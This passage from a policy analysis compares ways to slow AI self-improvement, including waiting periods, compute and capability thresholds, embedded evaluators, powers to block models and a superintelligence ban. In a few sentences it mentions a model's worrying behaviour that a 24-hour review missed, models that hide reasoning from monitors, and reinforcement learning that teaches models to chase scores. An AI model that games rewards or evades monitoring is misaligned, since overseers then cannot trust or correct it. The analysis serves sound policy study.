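In the running example, the legislature needs another 2.4 months, or about 73 days. Suppose three new models come before the dangerous capability. A 60-day wait for each would delay the capability by 30 days if every model made research 1.2 times as fast, and by 90 days if every model doubled the speed of research. Only the second delay would give the legislature enough time.

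The wait also gives people time to study the new model. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use took 24 hours and missed its most worrying behaviour. A 14-day wait is just long enough for one of METR's time-horizon evaluations, which take one to two weeks, and leaves little time to fix any problems. A 60-day wait would allow several tests and some fixes.

Companies could get around such a rule by releasing improvements in steps too small to trigger the wait, or by using an unfinished model before declaring its training complete. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research, since a better way to supervise AI agents may also make them more productive. An agency that can extend the wait could perhaps deal with both workarounds, but only if it knows which models the company is using internally, and for what.

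### Thresholds for capability or for computing power

Amodei would also let the government block the training or use of models that pass certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). A company could move as fast as it liked between levels but would have to show better safeguards before crossing the next one. The length of any delay would depend on how quickly safety work succeeds, rather than being fixed in advance.

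Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Computing power is easier to measure, and an inspector can check it before training begins, but Anthropic had said in the policy framework it published in June that the amount needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework starts with a computing threshold and proposes moving to a capability threshold later.

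IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on December 4 that the company had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. A cap at that level would have left most of them unaffected in a year when Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed. In Gan's model, too, halving the computing power for research delayed the end of the takeoff by only four months.

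Computing power is still useful for deciding whom to regulate. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that without compute thresholds, startups with harmless models would have to run expensive tests. Anthropic's June framework, for example, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

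OpenAI favours setting the thresholds by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely options. Perplexity is closely tied to the "loss" that developers try to reduce in pretraining, and Pachocki has proposed a common limit on that loss.

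Kaplan's reply was that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

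A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan warned that such a limit could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly built tasks can teach models to chase scores. He would rather combine tests of finished models with embedded auditors, a waiting period and measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

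These figures are a good argument against using loss alone, but OpenAI had proposed using perplexity together with other evaluations. OpenAI also has a safety reason to watch pretraining. It says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor them. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which hides it from people.

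Neither company has said where the thresholds should be. Amodei's essay leaves the values to a qualified agency, which is consistent with his earlier warning about laws that lock in the wrong details, and he calls the proposal an early outline. But until someone sets the values, nobody can tell whether the rule would have stopped any existing model or would stop none for several years. Thresholds are also harder to apply to training, because a regulator can test what a finished model can do but would have to block training based on a forecast or on tests of a half-trained model.

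### A ban on superintelligence

Some members of Congress oppose even slower progress towards superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to Amodei's November essay by writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A ban would preserve the time to set safety measures for as long as it held, and officials wouldn't have to judge at every step whether safeguards had kept up.

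Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first of these arguments works only against a halt that China doesn't join. thezvi asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks superintelligence can be safe or how he would find out that it isn't. These are fair questions, since the argument against a ban depends mostly on the belief that superintelligence can be safe.

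A ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control" sets a capability threshold, which someone would have to turn into a test that a company can fail before it has built the system. OpenAI's position is similar in some ways to that of the ban's supporters. It proposes "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people and says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Unlike a ban, however, its limits can change as safety techniques improve.

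### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator can shorten the response by noticing a problem before the public could. In the slower case of the running example, the legislature would have finished nine months early if it had recognised the danger immediately, but a ten-month delay in recognising it made the legislature one month late. If an evaluator cut that delay to two months, the legislature would finish seven months early. In the faster case, the legislature would be late even if it recognised the danger on the first day, so evaluators would help only in combination with other measures.

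Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, examine how it trains its models and test the finished ones. They would also make other measures possible, such as a waiting period, which requires someone to check that companies observe it. Rivals can also sustain mutual restraint more easily when neither can hide a stronger model.

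Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

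So far, the public has not received more evidence when METR has had deeper access. In a pilot in early 2026, METR examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR saw far more when it later investigated Anthropic's research speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

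Thezvi concludes that the promise of employee-like access has not fully held up in practice, because companies with no misconduct to hide still have valuable methods to protect. That seems right, but evaluators can be useful without publishing those methods. METR's finding that progress had nearly doubled was new to many outsiders, even with the evidence redacted. If a government agency could read the full version, keeping methods secret from rivals would do less damage to safety.

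### Powers to block a model

An evaluator who finds a danger can only report it, and thezvi's main complaint about tests and audits is that they have no "teeth". He also doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another as its own policy.

Amodei proposes letting regulators stop a model that poses an unacceptable risk, a power he had already called for in June. Under the November outline, government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a model's training run, its use inside the company, or its release. Auditors would also stage mock attacks to test how well companies protect their model weights.

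The main benefit is a faster response once the law exists. If an agency with this power needed two months to test a model and decide, R would fall from 15 months to two for every later danger the law covered. In the faster case, that would turn a deficit of 2.4 months into a margin of 10.6 months. But the legislature has to pass the law first, so the agency must have the power before the danger appears.

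The bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, now called the FRONTIER Act, would let the government impose emergency restrictions when a catastrophe was imminent, according to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly audits. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire licensed assessors to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, including for models used only internally. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review instead, because he thinks private audits are not enough.

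Amuseonx fears that incumbents would benefit, because if only a few organisations qualify as assessors and each appointment takes months, the shortage could keep challengers out as effectively as a ban. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects more broadly that Amodei's plan would let companies with large legal teams write the rules. He also says Amodei gives no thought to who controls the officials with the power to shut models down.

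The high spending limits address the concern for small companies, which would never need an assessor. They help less when a challenger has just grown large enough to threaten the leaders, because the heaviest duties would begin then. Assessors are also in short supply. METR needed about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to investigate one question at one company, and it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The bill requires Congress's watchdog to review the assessor market every year, including its capacity and barriers to entry. These reviews would reveal a shortage but would not fix it.

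Anthropic's conduct in Washington gives critics another reason for suspicion. Diario TI reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks the company lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in his essays. A draft law from Anthropic that became known in October would have overridden state laws, while Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should be free to go further than Congress. These are reasons to judge the company by the legislation it supports in Congress, but they don't show that a power to block dangerous models is a bad idea.

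### Rules that can change without a new law

A power to block models won't stay useful for long if the law also fixes what counts as dangerous. The US clean-air rules that Congress tied to an outdated ozone standard had this problem. Several of the 2026 proposals avoid it by putting the duty in the statute and letting an agency set the numbers. Anthropic's June framework would require a review, at least once a year, of which developers it covers. Under Amodei's November outline, an agency would set the capability thresholds and could lengthen the waiting period.

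A legislature could apply Karnofsky's advice about early, imperfect safety policies by starting with a rough threshold and letting an agency correct it within months. In the previous section's decision problem, acting early with a half-effective rule was worthwhile only if the chance of missing the window was above 69%. When the rule could be corrected later, that figure fell to 40%.

Flexibility also lets a later administration loosen the rules without a vote. Under Amodei's outline, an agency like the American AI testing centre would set the thresholds, and that centre dropped "safety" from its name after a change of government. A statute could guard against this by setting a minimum that the agency could only raise. Congress would also have to give the agency this power explicitly, because judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of vague laws.

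### How the measures compare

| Measure | Does it bind every rival? | Can anyone check compliance? | How soon can it start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No, only Anthropic | Yes, but only people inside the company | Already in force |
| A 60- to 90-day wait set by law | American frontier developers | Yes, if evaluators can see which models do research | After a new law |
| Capability thresholds | American frontier developers | Not until an agency chooses tests and values | After a new law and the agency's decisions |
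| Embedded evaluators | No, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI so far | In part, because companies redact reports | Already at work |
| Power to block models | American developers the law covers | Easily for releases, less easily for internal use | After a new law, then possibly within weeks |
| Ban on superintelligence | American developers | Only with a workable definition | After a new law |

The measures that have started bind one or two companies, and the ones that would bind all American developers need Congress to act. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei now says voluntary commitments are not enough, because a single company that abandons them could endanger the public. OpenAI also wants shared standards, so that careful companies don't lose out to careless ones, but its statement doesn't specify a role for the government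 in setting them.

No measure in the table binds Chinese developers. Amodei would try to slow them with export controls that block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres elsewhere. Without such controls, each day that a waiting period delays American developers shortens their lead by a day. Three 60-day waits would shorten a three-month lead by about a month if each new model made research 1.2 times as fast, but would eliminate the lead if each model doubled the speed of research, so the waits would use up more of the lead when they do more to slow self-improvement.

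A law could also come too late for the danger Amodei described in September, since his 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027. If Congress began on the day of his November essay and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, the law would take effect at the end of November 2027. Congress has rarely moved that fast on AI, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports little enthusiasm for the proposals outside Anthropic. For most of 2027, American developers will probably face only voluntary waits, and Anthropic describes its own as an experiment.
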